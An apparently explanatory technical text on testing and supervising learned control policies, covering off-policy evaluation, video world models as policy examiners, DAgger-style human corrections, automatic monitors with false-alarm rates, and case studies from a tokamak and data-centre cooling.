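Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) treats the expert's mistakes as correct. If the operator overheats the offices every Monday, a policy that does the same passes the comparison with the operator's behaviour, and one that avoids the waste looks worse. IRL also can't detect differences in anything the comparison leaves out. Comparing a policy with the expert's records would reveal that it runs a compressor at 0.1 per cent of capacity only if the records include the compressor's setting. If they contain only room temperatures, the policy may look identical to the expert even if it is wearing out the compressor.

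Inverse reinforcement learning also gives the policy little guidance in situations the expert never faced. Visiting them counts as a departure from expert behaviour, which encourages the policy to stay away, but the expert's records don't show what to do after a sensor fails or a pipe bursts. If the policy trains only in a surrogate, its behaviour is compared with the expert's only in situations the surrogate can produce. If the surrogate never predicts breakdowns, the comparison can't reveal that the policy causes them.

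Rare disasters can go unnoticed even with full access to the real system. Suppose a policy behaves exactly like the expert in 99 out of 100 rollouts and wrecks the machine at the start of the remaining one. Its average mismatch m is about 0.01, so over 100 steps the linear bound limits the average loss to about 1 point. But the bound holds only if no single step can lose more than 1 point. If a wreck loses 5,000 points, the average loss is 50 points per rollout, and a sample of 50 rollouts has a 61 per cent chance of containing no wreck.

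## Testing the policy before deployment

Training raises a policy's return in the surrogate, so a high return there is weak evidence that the policy will do well elsewhere. More rollouts in the same surrogate don't help much, because they repeat its errors. The team needs scores from sources that weren't used in training, and eventually from the real system.

### Why the best-scoring policy disappoints

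Suppose a team trains 20 policies, each with a true return of 60 points, and the scores it gives them have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The errors average out to about zero over the 20 policies, but the team deploys only the policy with the highest score. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so that policy scores about 69, or 9 points above its true return. With 1,000 equally good policies, the highest score would be about 16 points too high.

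If the policies do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. For example, if their true returns also have a standard deviation of 5, the scores have a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1, and the winner leads the average by about 13 points. On average, half of that lead disappears in an accurate test.

A retest can miss the problem if it repeats the original test's errors. Suppose the standard deviation of 5 combines luck in the rollouts, with a standard deviation of 3, and the surrogate's error about each policy, with a standard deviation of 4 (3² + 4² = 5²). Fresh rollouts in the same surrogate remove the luck but not the surrogate's error, so the winner still looks about 6 points too good (9.3 × 16/25), however many rollouts the team adds. A second surrogate with unrelated errors would remove the bias. If its errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the first surrogate's, about 3 points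 would remain.

Training searches through far more than 20 candidates and moves towards the surrogate's errors, so the overestimate can be much larger than these figures. If the team then runs 20 policies in a simulator and keeps the best, the same effect makes the winner's simulator score too high. The team should therefore keep at least one set of test conditions for the end and not use it to make any choices before then.

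### A second surrogate, then the simulator

The easiest outside check is to test the policy in a second surrogate, trained on other data and preferably of a different design. For a building, the team could train the policy in a surrogate fitted to last winter's log, then test it in one fitted to the log from the winter before. The second surrogate must also pass the usual accuracy tests, since an inaccurate one could make a good policy look bad. A large drop in return suggests that the policy relies on something peculiar to the first surrogate. A small drop is weaker evidence that the policy is sound, because both surrogates can lack the same variable or inherit the same simulator's flaw.

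If a detailed simulator exists, the next step is to test the policy in it. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for learned models of robot tasks, trains a policy inside a learned model and then scores it in the simulator that supplied the training data. It evaluates transfer to physical robots separately.

The team should run saved versions of the policy from throughout training in the simulator, not just the last one. If the return in the surrogate keeps rising while the return in the simulator falls, the policy has begun to exploit the surrogate, and an earlier version is probably better. The team should also vary the values that the simulator's builders had to guess, such as the insulation of the walls or the delay of a motor. Varying these values doesn't reveal effects that the simulator leaves out, such as a real compressor's minimum running level.

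### Estimates from logged data

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates a new policy's return from records of an old one. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) divides these methods into those that learn a model from the records and run the new policy in it, and those that work without one. The second kind is more useful here because it doesn't depend on another surrogate.

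The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to logged rollouts that the new policy would have been likely to produce:

estimated return = (1/n) × [ w(1)G(1) + w(2)G(2) + … + w(n)G(n) ]

Here G(i) is the return of logged rollout i. Its weight w(i) is the product, over all steps, of

(probability that the new policy takes the logged action) / (probability that the old policy took it).

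Suppose the old controller preheated a building on a random 10 per cent of nights, and the new policy always preheats. For one-night rollouts, each preheated night gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and every other night gets zero. With 1,000 logged nights, the estimate is roughly the average return of the 100 or so preheated ones. But a ten-night rollout gets a nonzero weight only if the old controller preheated on all ten nights, which it would do about once in ten billion rollouts.

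Smaller changes to a policy also become hard to evaluate as the horizon grows. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions by tossing a coin, and the new one picks the first action 60 per cent of the time. Each step multiplies a rollout's importance weight by 1.2 or 0.8. The average squared multiplier is 1.04, so over 100 steps the average squared weight is 1.04^100, or about 50. A thousand logged rollouts then carry about as much information as 20 rollouts of the new policy. If the new policy picks the first action 90 per cent of the time, a thousand logged rollouts of only ten steps carry about as much information as seven.

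Several refinements reduce this variance. One weights each reward only by the choices made up to that step. Another divides by the sum of the weights instead of n, which introduces a small bias but prevents one huge weight from producing an absurd estimate. A third, the *doubly robust* estimator, uses a surrogate's prediction as a starting point and the log to correct it. For a single step,

estimate = average of [ q(new policy) + w × (r − q(logged action)) ],

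where q is the predicted reward and r is the recorded one. If a surrogate predicts 8 points for preheating and the preheated nights actually earned 6, the correction averages −2 and the estimate is 6. Good predictions make the correction small, which limits the damage that large weights can do. Nan Jiang and Lihong Li extended this estimator to sequences of decisions in 2016, but long horizons remain difficult.

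All these methods require the probability that the old policy would take each action, and they can't evaluate an action it never took. Logs from a thermostat that follows a fixed rule are therefore almost useless for evaluating a different rule. If the old policy also responded to something missing from the log, such as the wind, the weights are wrong. The Taobao search engine is close to the ideal case because some of its rankings were random and had little effect on later ones. Off-policy evaluation can at best check short segments of a heat-pump policy's 1,344 steps.

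### Staged trials, and how many are enough

In the first real trials, the policy should compute its actions while the old controller still runs the machine. This exposes impossible or extreme commands at no risk, but doesn't show what those commands would do. The policy can then take over for short periods in mild conditions, and later for longer periods in harsher ones, with limits on its actions and a backup controller ready. Before each stage, the team should decide what results would allow the next stage and what would stop the trials, so that they aren't tempted to stop testing after a lucky run. A person or an automatic monitor has to watch the policy both during these trials and after deployment.

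If a policy fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a policy completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1 per cent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent, and bringing it back to 1 per cent takes about 473 trials in total, with no further failures. A team that repairs the policy after a failure has a new policy, so strictly the count starts again.

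The assumption most likely to fail is that the trials are independent. Suppose a robot performs 30 trials on each of ten days, and whether it fails depends only on that day's lighting. The 300 trials then amount to ten independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 26 per cent. The test conditions also have to resemble those after deployment, so 300 trials without a failure in October do not guarantee reliability in January, when conditions may differ.

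Comparing two policies also takes more trials than people tend to expect. If one succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, and each gets 20 trials, the worse one will score higher about one time in five. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level requires about 350 trials of each policy. Running both from the same starting scenes reduces this number if some scenes are harder than others.

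### Video models as examiners

Testing a robot meant to handle many tasks quickly requires an impractical number of real trials, which is the main reason for the recent interest in testing robot policies in video world models. The policy receives a starting image and an instruction, and chooses actions. The video model generates the images that would follow, the policy responds to those, and the cycle repeats. At the end, a person or a vision-language model (an AI model that interprets images and text) judges whether the robot completed the task.

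Quevedo and colleagues tested an early version of their video model by comparing the success rates it predicted with those in LIBERO, a conventional simulator. They used the policy OpenVLA, which had supplied some of the video model's training data. On four groups of tasks, OpenVLA's true success rates were 91, 72, 56 and 47 per cent, and the video model predicted 69, 56, 28 and 16. These predictions were all too low, but in the right order. When the researchers added random noise to OpenVLA's actions at three increasing levels, the true rates were 9, 6 and 0 per cent, and the predictions were too high, at 50, 28 and 12.

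The paper concludes that the model preserves the relative ranking of policies, which is true within each set of results but not between them. The predicted success rate for the original OpenVLA averages 42 per cent over the four groups, below the 50 per cent predicted for the version with the least noise. The true averages are about 67 and 9 per cent. The estimates have wide margins of error, but the predictions don't show the true 58-point difference. The vision-language judge probably didn't cause the error, since it very rarely accepted a failed attempt as a success. The video model tended to generate false successes when the actions were unfamiliar, which is worrying for anyone comparing an old policy with one from a new training method.

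A later version, *WorldGym*, by Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, compares predicted policy performance with results from real robots and reports a high correlation. According to a third-party summary of *WorldGym*, the test covered three policies on 17 tasks, with ten trials per task. The real success rates were 18.5, 20.0 and 70.6 per cent, and the predicted rates were 15.5, 23.8 and 67.4 per cent. Across individual tasks, the correlation was 0.78. The predicted order of the three policies is correct, but with about 170 trials per policy, the 1.5-point difference between the real success rates of the two weaker policies could easily be chance. The test mainly shows that the model can be used to identify one much better policy.

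In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues adapted Google DeepMind's Veo video generator to a two-armed robot. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies on five tasks. In 80 ordinary combinations of scene and instruction, the model ranked the policies accurately, and predicted success correlated strongly with real success, but the predicted rates were too low. For one policy, the team also changed the background, added distracting toys, or asked for an unfamiliar object. Predicted and real success had a correlation of 0.86 across these conditions, and the model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would be the hardest change.

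The Veo system was also useful for finding dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the robot reached for a red block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The researchers recreated both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. A search like this doesn't require accurate success rates, because the team can check each suspected failure on a real robot. It can't show that no other failures exist. The episodes lasted only eight seconds, and the model sometimes made objects appear from nowhere.

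Other models make tasks look easier than they are. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both the proposed model and the baseline did this in a comparison of three policies on three tasks, with five real rollouts for each combination. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline model tended to show failed grasps as successful, which inflated the scores of weak policies most. Further training reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a simulator rather than a real robot.

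| Test | Policies and comparison | Agreement | Predicted success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quevedo and colleagues, early version | One policy and three noisy versions, against a simulator | Right order within each group | Too low for the familiar policy, far too high for the noisy ones |
| *WorldGym* | Three policies, about 170 real trials each | Correlation 0.78 across tasks | Within 4 points for each policy |
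| Choromanski and colleagues | Eight policies, over 1,600 real trials in all | Accurate ranking, strong correlation | Too low |
| *Persistent Robot World Models* | Three policies, 45 real rollouts in all | Better than the baseline | Too high |
| *DreamTrue* | Four policies in 24 conditions, against a simulator | Rank correlation 0.94 | Nearly unbiased on average, typically off by 7 points |

The highest correlations come from comparisons with RoboArena, a project that tests general-purpose policies on real robots. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, which appears to present the same work, says the test covered eight policies and 4,188 simulated rollouts. Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* reports 0.95 for eight policies and 1,450 simulated rollouts, but Runway is assessing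 its own product. With only eight policies, a correlation of 0.95 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.99.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, each with 90 real sessions. However, this was an open-loop test, in which the model received the first image and the actions the policy had taken in the real session. Those actions contain clues about what happened. For instance, if the arm goes back for a second grasp, the first one probably failed. The test also requires a real session for every prediction, so it can't show how well the model would evaluate a policy that has never run on a robot. DreamTrue also used action sequences supplied in advance.

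The evidence for video models is weaker when tasks need precise contact or many steps. *Ctrl-World* (2025) had policies respond to images generated by a video model, and found that they followed instructions much as they do on real robots. Training on generated data raised a policy's success on new instructions from 38.7 to 83.4 per cent. But the paper also reports failures on precise interactions and long tasks, and says the model is unlikely to be accurate enough to improve success on familiar instructions.

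### Why ranking is easier than predicting a success rate

Correlation between predicted and true success rates doesn't detect errors that shift all the predictions by the same amount or multiply them all by the same positive factor. For example, if three policies succeed 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the time and a model predicts 10, 25 and 40 per cent, the ranking is perfect and the correlation is exactly 1, but every prediction is half the true rate.

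Errors shared by all the policies also cancel when the team subtracts one policy's predicted rate from another's. Suppose the shared error, perhaps caused by the model making all objects too slippery, has a standard deviation of 10 points, and each policy's individual error has a standard deviation of 3. A single predicted rate is then typically off by about 10.4 points, but the difference between two policies is off by only about 4.2.

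This advantage disappears if the error depends on the policy, as it did for the noisy versions of OpenVLA. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits an error in the model. A policy trained in the model is likely to do both. *World-Gymnast* (2026), which trains policies inside WorldGym, therefore also tests them on real robot arms. For each rollout in WorldGym, it takes the majority vote of five judgements by a vision-language model. If the judgements were independent and each had a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, the vote would be wrong about 6 per cent of the time. But voting doesn't help if the video shows a success that wouldn't have happened on a real robot.

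The correlation also depends on how much the policies' true success rates vary. Suppose a model's predictions are typically off by 7 points. If the true success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation will be about 0.96. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, as it might be for several versions of one policy, the correlation will be about 0.58. A correlation published for a varied group of policies is therefore a poor guide to how well the same model would rank a team's final candidates.

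Correlations from narrower or noisier comparisons are lower. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88 with 20 real trials per policy. *Physical Canvas* (2026) calculated a separate correlation for each of four tasks, using three policies and batches of 20 scenes. These averaged 0.60 for one version of its model and 0.89 for a version with additional training on the physical state. Some of the shortfall comes from noise in the real trials, since a success rate near 50 per cent measured over 20 trials has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The model also matters, as Scardecchia and Yang showed in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), where changing how the model compresses images raised the correlation with real results by up to 0.45.

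*GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that a video model used to evaluate policies should preserve their ranking, success rates and risk profile, but its main measure is a correlation of success rates. That is enough to discard weak candidates, but a decision to deploy depends on the success rates and risk profile themselves. A model that is typically off by 7 percentage points can't distinguish a 1 per cent failure rate from a 5 per cent one.

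A few real trials can correct a biased prediction. Suppose a model predicts 70 per cent success over 1,000 scenes. The team also runs the real robot in 50 of those scenes, and it succeeds in 30, while the model predicted 36 successes. The real rate is 12 points lower, so the corrected estimate is 58 per cent. If the model was wrong about ten of the 50 scenes (eight false successes and two false failures), this estimate has a standard error of about 6 points, compared with 7 for the 50 real trials alone. The correction removes the bias, but the simulated scenes add little precision unless the model also predicts individual outcomes well.

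### A policy tested on a real plasma

In 2024, Jaemin Seo, Egemen Kolemen and colleagues described in *Nature* a policy that was trained on a learned model and then used on a tokamak, a large and expensive fusion machine that holds hot plasma in a ring with magnetic fields. Raising the plasma's pressure makes fusion more efficient, but it can also cause a tearing instability, in which the magnetic field lines break and reconnect. This can lead to a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma that may damage the machine.

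The team trained a neural network on past experiments at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The network took measurements of the plasma and the proposed control settings, and predicted the pressure and the likelihood of tearing a moment later. The team then trained the policy on this network by reinforcement learning. The policy could adjust the power of the heating beams and the shape of the plasma. Its reward increased with pressure while the predicted likelihood of tearing stayed below a threshold, and became a penalty above it.

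On the real tokamak, the policy kept the predicted likelihood of tearing below the threshold while maintaining high performance, even under conditions that favour tearing. In a comparison experiment with conventional control, the plasma developed a tearing instability and was lost. The predicted likelihood alone would be weak evidence, because it comes from the same network used to train the policy. The result is convincing because whether the plasma actually tears is a test independent of that network.

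The design also limited compounding error, because the policy received new measurements throughout the experiment and never had to rely on a long chain of predictions. But experiments on a tokamak are scarce, and even ten in a row without an instability would leave a failure rate of up to 26 per cent possible. A disruption would also do far more harm in a larger reactor such as ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France. The experiments show that a policy trained on a learned model can control a real plasma, but not how reliably it would do so over years of operation.

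In 2025, Rohit Sonker and colleagues reported a later DIII-D controller that combines a learned model of the plasma with a second statistical model. They update the second model between experiments so that it can correct the first one's errors after only a few trials. In live experiments on plasmas prone to tearing, the controller succeeded half the time, which is somewhat more than double the historical rate but still far from what a power plant would need.

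### A policy that nobody can try out first

Economic policies can't be tested in a short, supervised experiment, as a tokamak controller can. The AI Economist team, which first trained a simulated planner to set taxes, later applied the method to the COVID-19 pandemic. Its simulation, fitted to American data, covered how strictly each state restricted activity and how much the federal government paid in subsidies. In a 2021 paper, Alexander Trott, Stephan Zheng and colleagues reported that the learned policies achieved better combined health and economic outcomes in the simulation than the actual policies had. The learned policies still did well when the researchers set the simulation's infection rates too high or too low.

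That test is worthwhile, because a policy that works only for one exact infection rate would be useless. But it covers only errors in the simulation's parameters. If people respond to restrictions or subsidies in ways the simulation doesn't represent, every version of it is wrong in the same way.

The team had said an earlier version of the AI Economist was not ready for real policy, and robustness to calibration errors doesn't change that. Records of past policies aren't an adequate test either, because governments chose those policies in response to events and only a few dozen states tried them. The advantage of such a policy will have been shown only in simulation until a government tries one on a small scale, perhaps by varying a subsidy at random between districts.

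## Human supervision during deployment

A person can supervise a policy in four ways. They can label states the policy has reached with the action they would have taken there, watch the machine and take over the controls, approve or reject actions before the machine carries them out, or do other work and step in when an alarm sounds. Labelling trains the policy to handle its mistakes, but only after it has made them. The other three can stop a mistake from doing damage, provided the person recognises it in time.

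### Labelling the states that the policy reaches

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced the standard labelling procedure, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"):

1. Record an expert doing the task and train a policy to copy the recorded actions.
2. Run the policy and save every state it reaches. In early rounds the expert can control some of the steps, because a poor policy spends much of its time in states that a better one never visits.
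3. Ask the expert which action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best on validation data.

Behaviour cloning stops after step 1. With DAgger, if the policy lets a house get cold, the next round's training data include what the expert would do in a cold house.

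As a result, errors grow more slowly. Let e be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's choice, averaged over the states that the policy itself reaches. Let R be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Start with a rollout that the expert controls throughout. Then give the policy the first step, then the first two, and so on until it controls all H. Each extra step costs at most R times the chance of a wrong action at that step, so

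loss ≤ R × e × H.

With H = 100 and e = 0.01, the policy loses at most 1 point if R = 1 and 5 points if R = 5. The corresponding limit for behaviour cloning was about 50 points. But if even the expert can't recover from a mistake, R can be close to 100 and the limit rises to about 100 points, which is too high to exclude any possible loss.

The policy has to match the expert in both good and bad states, so e may be larger than cloning's error on the expert's own states. The guarantee also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to R × H, which for a long task is more than most experts would be willing to complete.

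People also find it hard to give good labels. Someone who labels a car's steering while the policy drives is turning a wheel that doesn't control the car. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that this can reduce safety, and that the apparent lag between wheel and car makes the labels worse. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) adds that people act partly on memory, so an expert may choose differently on two visits to the same state. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) notes that teachers make mistakes and have to adapt to a learner whose behaviour keeps changing. It also covers methods that require less from the teacher, such as rating a movement or choosing the better of two.

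### Taking over the controls

Kelly and colleagues proposed human-gated DAgger, in which a person watches the policy and takes over whenever they think it necessary. The person has full control until they hand it back, so their recorded actions are ones they carried out themselves. The method also learns a threshold on the policy's uncertainty, to predict where the trained policy will perform well. In simulated and real driving, it did better than DAgger and behaviour cloning.

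*MILE* also learns from the moments when the person leaves the robot alone. It assumes that people compare the action they would take with the one they expect from the robot, and that intervening costs them some effort, c:

probability of intervening = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c).

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the number in brackets. With c = 2, the person intervenes 84 per cent of the time when their action is worth 3 points more than the robot's, and 16 per cent of the time when it is worth 1 point more. So if the person does nothing, the robot's action was probably almost as good as theirs.

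The researchers tested this on a robot arm that had to push an octagonal block through a hole with very little clearance. The starting policy, trained on 120 demonstrations, couldn't do the task. After four rounds with three supervised attempts each, the robot succeeded 80 per cent of the time, while policies trained by other correction methods barely improved. In a separate study, ten participants intervened about 30 to 40 per cent of the time, so supervising the early rounds took substantial effort.

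The model in *MILE* leaves out the supervisor's habit of waiting to see whether the robot recovers, and it assumes that people know roughly what the robot will do next. It also treats inaction as evidence that the robot was doing well, even when the supervisor overlooked a slow error.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes HIL-SERL, which combines human corrections with reinforcement learning on the real robot. The policy learns from stored experience that includes demonstrations and corrections. It also learns from rewards, so it can outperform the person teaching it. The paper reports near-perfect success on tasks such as precision assembly after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Because a person has to be present to make corrections, the training time is also a rough measure of the human time needed per task.

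Newer systems try to get more from each correction. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts with 20 successful demonstrations for each of five real tasks, including precision assembly and handling deformable objects, and then has a person correct the robot as it practises. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes one method that uses the policy's uncertainty to bring in human help and another that learns to recover from mistakes on long tasks. It criticises such systems for having to learn the entire task by reinforcement learning and for not explicitly handling changes in what the camera sees.

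A team that reports results from supervised runs should count unaided successes separately from assisted ones. *ReF-HIL* tracks how often the robot succeeds by itself and how much a person intervenes. If a robot completes 95 of 100 runs, 30 of them with help, the policy completed 65 alone.

### When corrections do not help

A policy can keep making the same mistake despite repeated human corrections if it lacks information that the person uses. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, found such a case while investigating why many robot policies carry out several actions before processing a new camera image. This practice often raises success rates, even though acting without new images should make a policy worse. The usual explanation is compounding error, since a policy that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to go wrong.

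If that were the main reason, correcting the policy in states it had reached itself should remove much of the benefit. Zeng and colleagues tested this on a simulated task in which a robot screws a leg into a table. They trained policies on 200 demonstrations from each of two scripted experts. One expert acted only on the current and previous observations, while the other had hidden plans and pauses that imitated human habits. The policies received two camera frames at a time and carried out 1, 3, 6, 10 or 15 actions before the next observation.

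For each setting, the researchers marked the moment in failed runs when somebody should have intervened, reset the simulation to that moment, and recorded an expert correction. They collected three rounds of 40 corrections. The best number of actions between observations fell slightly for policies trained on the first expert, but did not noticeably change for those trained on the expert with human-like habits.

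The corrections fixed missed insertions and failed screwing, but they didn't stop the robot from repeatedly lining up the leg without ever inserting it. An expert with a memory knows how long it has been aligning the leg, but a policy that receives only two frames lacks that information. Longer action sequences help because they keep the robot on one plan for a while. When Zeng and colleagues gave policies trained on human demonstrations 16 or 20 frames instead of two, the policies did best when they took a new observation after every one or two actions.

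They conclude that compounding error matters but is secondary here. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy trained on the first expert did best when it took four actions between observations, so compounding error has more influence when data are scarce. The correction test covered one simulated task, and earlier work on a tool-hanging task found that longer action sequences still helped when the expert had no hidden memory. Even so, a supervisor who keeps correcting the same failure should check whether the policy can observe what the supervisor is responding to.

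### Judging imagined behaviour beforehand

A person can also judge what a policy would do before it controls the machine. ReQueST, the method in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), shows people imagined rollouts from a surrogate and uses their ratings to learn a reward function. It then uses this reward to control the agent. It looks for four kinds of rollout:

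- ones whose reward the learned function is least sure about, because a rating there is likely to change it most
- ones with the highest predicted reward, which reveal behaviour that scores well although people dislike it
- ones with the lowest predicted reward, which show dangerous states without anybody having to enter them
- ones unlike anything people have rated before.

In the paper's experiments, final performance was at least twice as good as with earlier methods in environments whose starting states differed from those in training.

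In 2022, Matthew Rahtz and colleagues extended the method in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Contractors supplied all the data for a task in which an agent collects objects in a three-dimensional world. The surrogate learned to generate images from the contractors' recordings of safe behavior. The resulting agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

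A person's rating of an imagined state can be correct even if the surrogate was wrong to predict that state. If they rate a state as bad because the robot touches a hand, the reward function learns something true, whether or not the robot would really have touched it. Approving a policy after watching its imagined rollouts, however, is only as reliable as the surrogate. A reviewer will probably notice objects that appear from nowhere, but can't notice a breakdown that the surrogate failed to predict, or a stumble from which the imagined robot recovers and the real one would not. The surrogates that wrongly predict that heating cools a room would also make a good heating policy look broken.

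### An automatic monitor and its false alarms

A program can monitor every step without the fatigue that affects human supervisors. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for robot policies that the user can run but not change. For each task, five networks learn from 200 rollouts, labelled as successes or failures, to estimate whether the policy is on course to finish. If their average estimate gets bad enough, a planner takes over. It tests many short action sequences in a surrogate model, executes the start of the best one, and returns control to the policy. Each round of planning takes about a tenth of a second.

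The researchers tested the monitor on ten simulated tabletop tasks with π0.5, a policy that follows written instructions. They shifted the starting positions so that π0.5 succeeded in only 72.6 per cent of runs, and compared 3,000 runs with and without the monitor from identical starting conditions. The monitor raised an alarm on 94 per cent of the runs that would have failed and on 16 per cent of those that would have succeeded. The success rate rose to 81.5 per cent, as the planner rescued 369 runs and spoiled 102 that the policy would have completed.

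The planner rescued about half of the failing runs in which it intervened and spoiled nearly 30 per cent of the good ones. Some of the damage came from model exploitation within the safeguard. In one task, the surrogate predicted that the gripper would grasp a thin wine bottle when the real gripper couldn't, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over. The planner rescued nine runs on that task and spoiled twelve.

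The value of an alarm also depends on how often the policy fails. The table applies the study's rates to a policy that fails in 1 per cent of runs.

| Out of 3,000 runs | Policy in the study | Policy that fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that would fail | 822 | 30 |
| Alarms on those runs | about 773 | about 28 |
| False alarms | about 348 | about 475 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 69% | 6% |
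| Runs rescued | 369 | about 13 |
| Runs spoiled | 102 | about 139 |

The monitor would lower the better policy's success rate from 99 to about 95 per cent. At these rates, the monitor helps only if the policy fails in more than about 9 per cent of runs. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 16 per cent to just under 1 per cent for half the alarms to be right at a 1 per cent failure rate.

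The false-alarm rate may well be lower for a better policy. On the study's easiest task, where π0.5 succeeded 98 per cent of the time, the monitor raised an alarm in only five of 300 runs, and the planner rescued one run and spoiled none. The calculation doesn't predict what would happen with a reliable policy, so a team has to measure the false-alarm rate again each time the policy improves.

In tests of a real robot opening a lunchbox, the policy succeeded in 40 per cent of 120 runs alone and in 60 per cent of 50 runs with the monitor. With so few runs, the true improvement could be from about 4 to 36 percentage points. Every failed run set off at least one alarm, so the failures came from what the planner did after the alarm.

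### Supervising a cooling system

Google's first AI system for data-centre cooling, from 2016, only recommended settings. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), managers decided whether to adopt them, and the cooling systems used around 40 per cent less energy. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. If recommendations came every five minutes, the interval used by the later system, an operator would have 288 to consider each day.

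The later system controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that different settings would produce. The program discards settings whose effects it can't predict with confidence and checks the rest against the operators' safety limits. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen settings against a separate set of limits before applying them. Operators can end AI control at any time, and it ends automatically if a limit is violated. In either case, conventional rules take over.

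Gamble and Gao report that when direct control began, efficiency was 12 per cent better than past performance, and nine months later it was around 30 per cent better. They kept the system within a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings for greater safety. Both figures are comparisons with the past, so other changes at the data centres may have contributed.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence from a later trial of a similar method at a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. For three months, the learned controller and the existing rules ran the cooling on alternate days. The researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand, leaving out the first two hours after each change. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent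 less at the other, and kept within the comfort limits about as well as the rules did.

Ten networks made the predictions, and the controller rejected any setting for which

average prediction + spread among the networks > limit.

Suppose the water must stay below 45 °F. A setting with a predicted maximum of 44 °F passes if the spread is 0.5 °F and fails if it is 1.5 °F. The controller predicted only 15 minutes ahead and received new measurements every five minutes, so errors had little time to compound. A hand-written rule set how many chillers ran, because the effects of that choice last for hours.

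The building's operator had to turn a switch before the learned controller could act. If the controller broke a limit by too much or found no acceptable setting, the old rules took over until a person turned the switch again. This prevented a faulty controller from repeatedly restarting itself.

Luo and colleagues also found that written limits can't replace human judgement. Building managers could easily say whether a situation was acceptable, but found it very hard to list every unacceptable one in advance. The final list had 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the resulting measurements. Some of these conflicted, leaving no permissible setting. The team found other mistakes by comparing the learned controller's decisions with those of the old rules, which sometimes produced settings that the learned controller wasn't allowed to use.

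*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence from these buildings as two live field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. It doesn't count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because that system may only have planned with a predictive model. The distinction matters little for supervision, since both methods use learned predictions to choose actions. In a separate Google study, *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) used a learned model to safely regulate temperatures and airflow on a server floor after a few hours of exploration. None of these trials shows how much human supervision contributed to safety. Luo and colleagues say their trials were too short to test each of their measures separately.

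### How well people supervise

Cooling systems are well suited to human supervision because they change slowly. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers in a simulator took to resume control when there was no emergency. The median was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if they had been reading, and the slowest took more than 25 seconds. A robot that acts 20 times a second completes about 92 actions in 4.6 seconds. People can react faster in an emergency, but they first have to notice it.

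People respond less often to an alarm that is frequently false. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found that about 90 per cent of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were right. If that pattern held for an alarm that is right 6 per cent of the time, people would ignore nearly all its warnings, including those of real failures.

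Such alarms are common in hospitals. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Barbara Drew and colleagues counted more than 2.5 million alarms in five intensive care units over 31 days. They examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89 per cent of them false.

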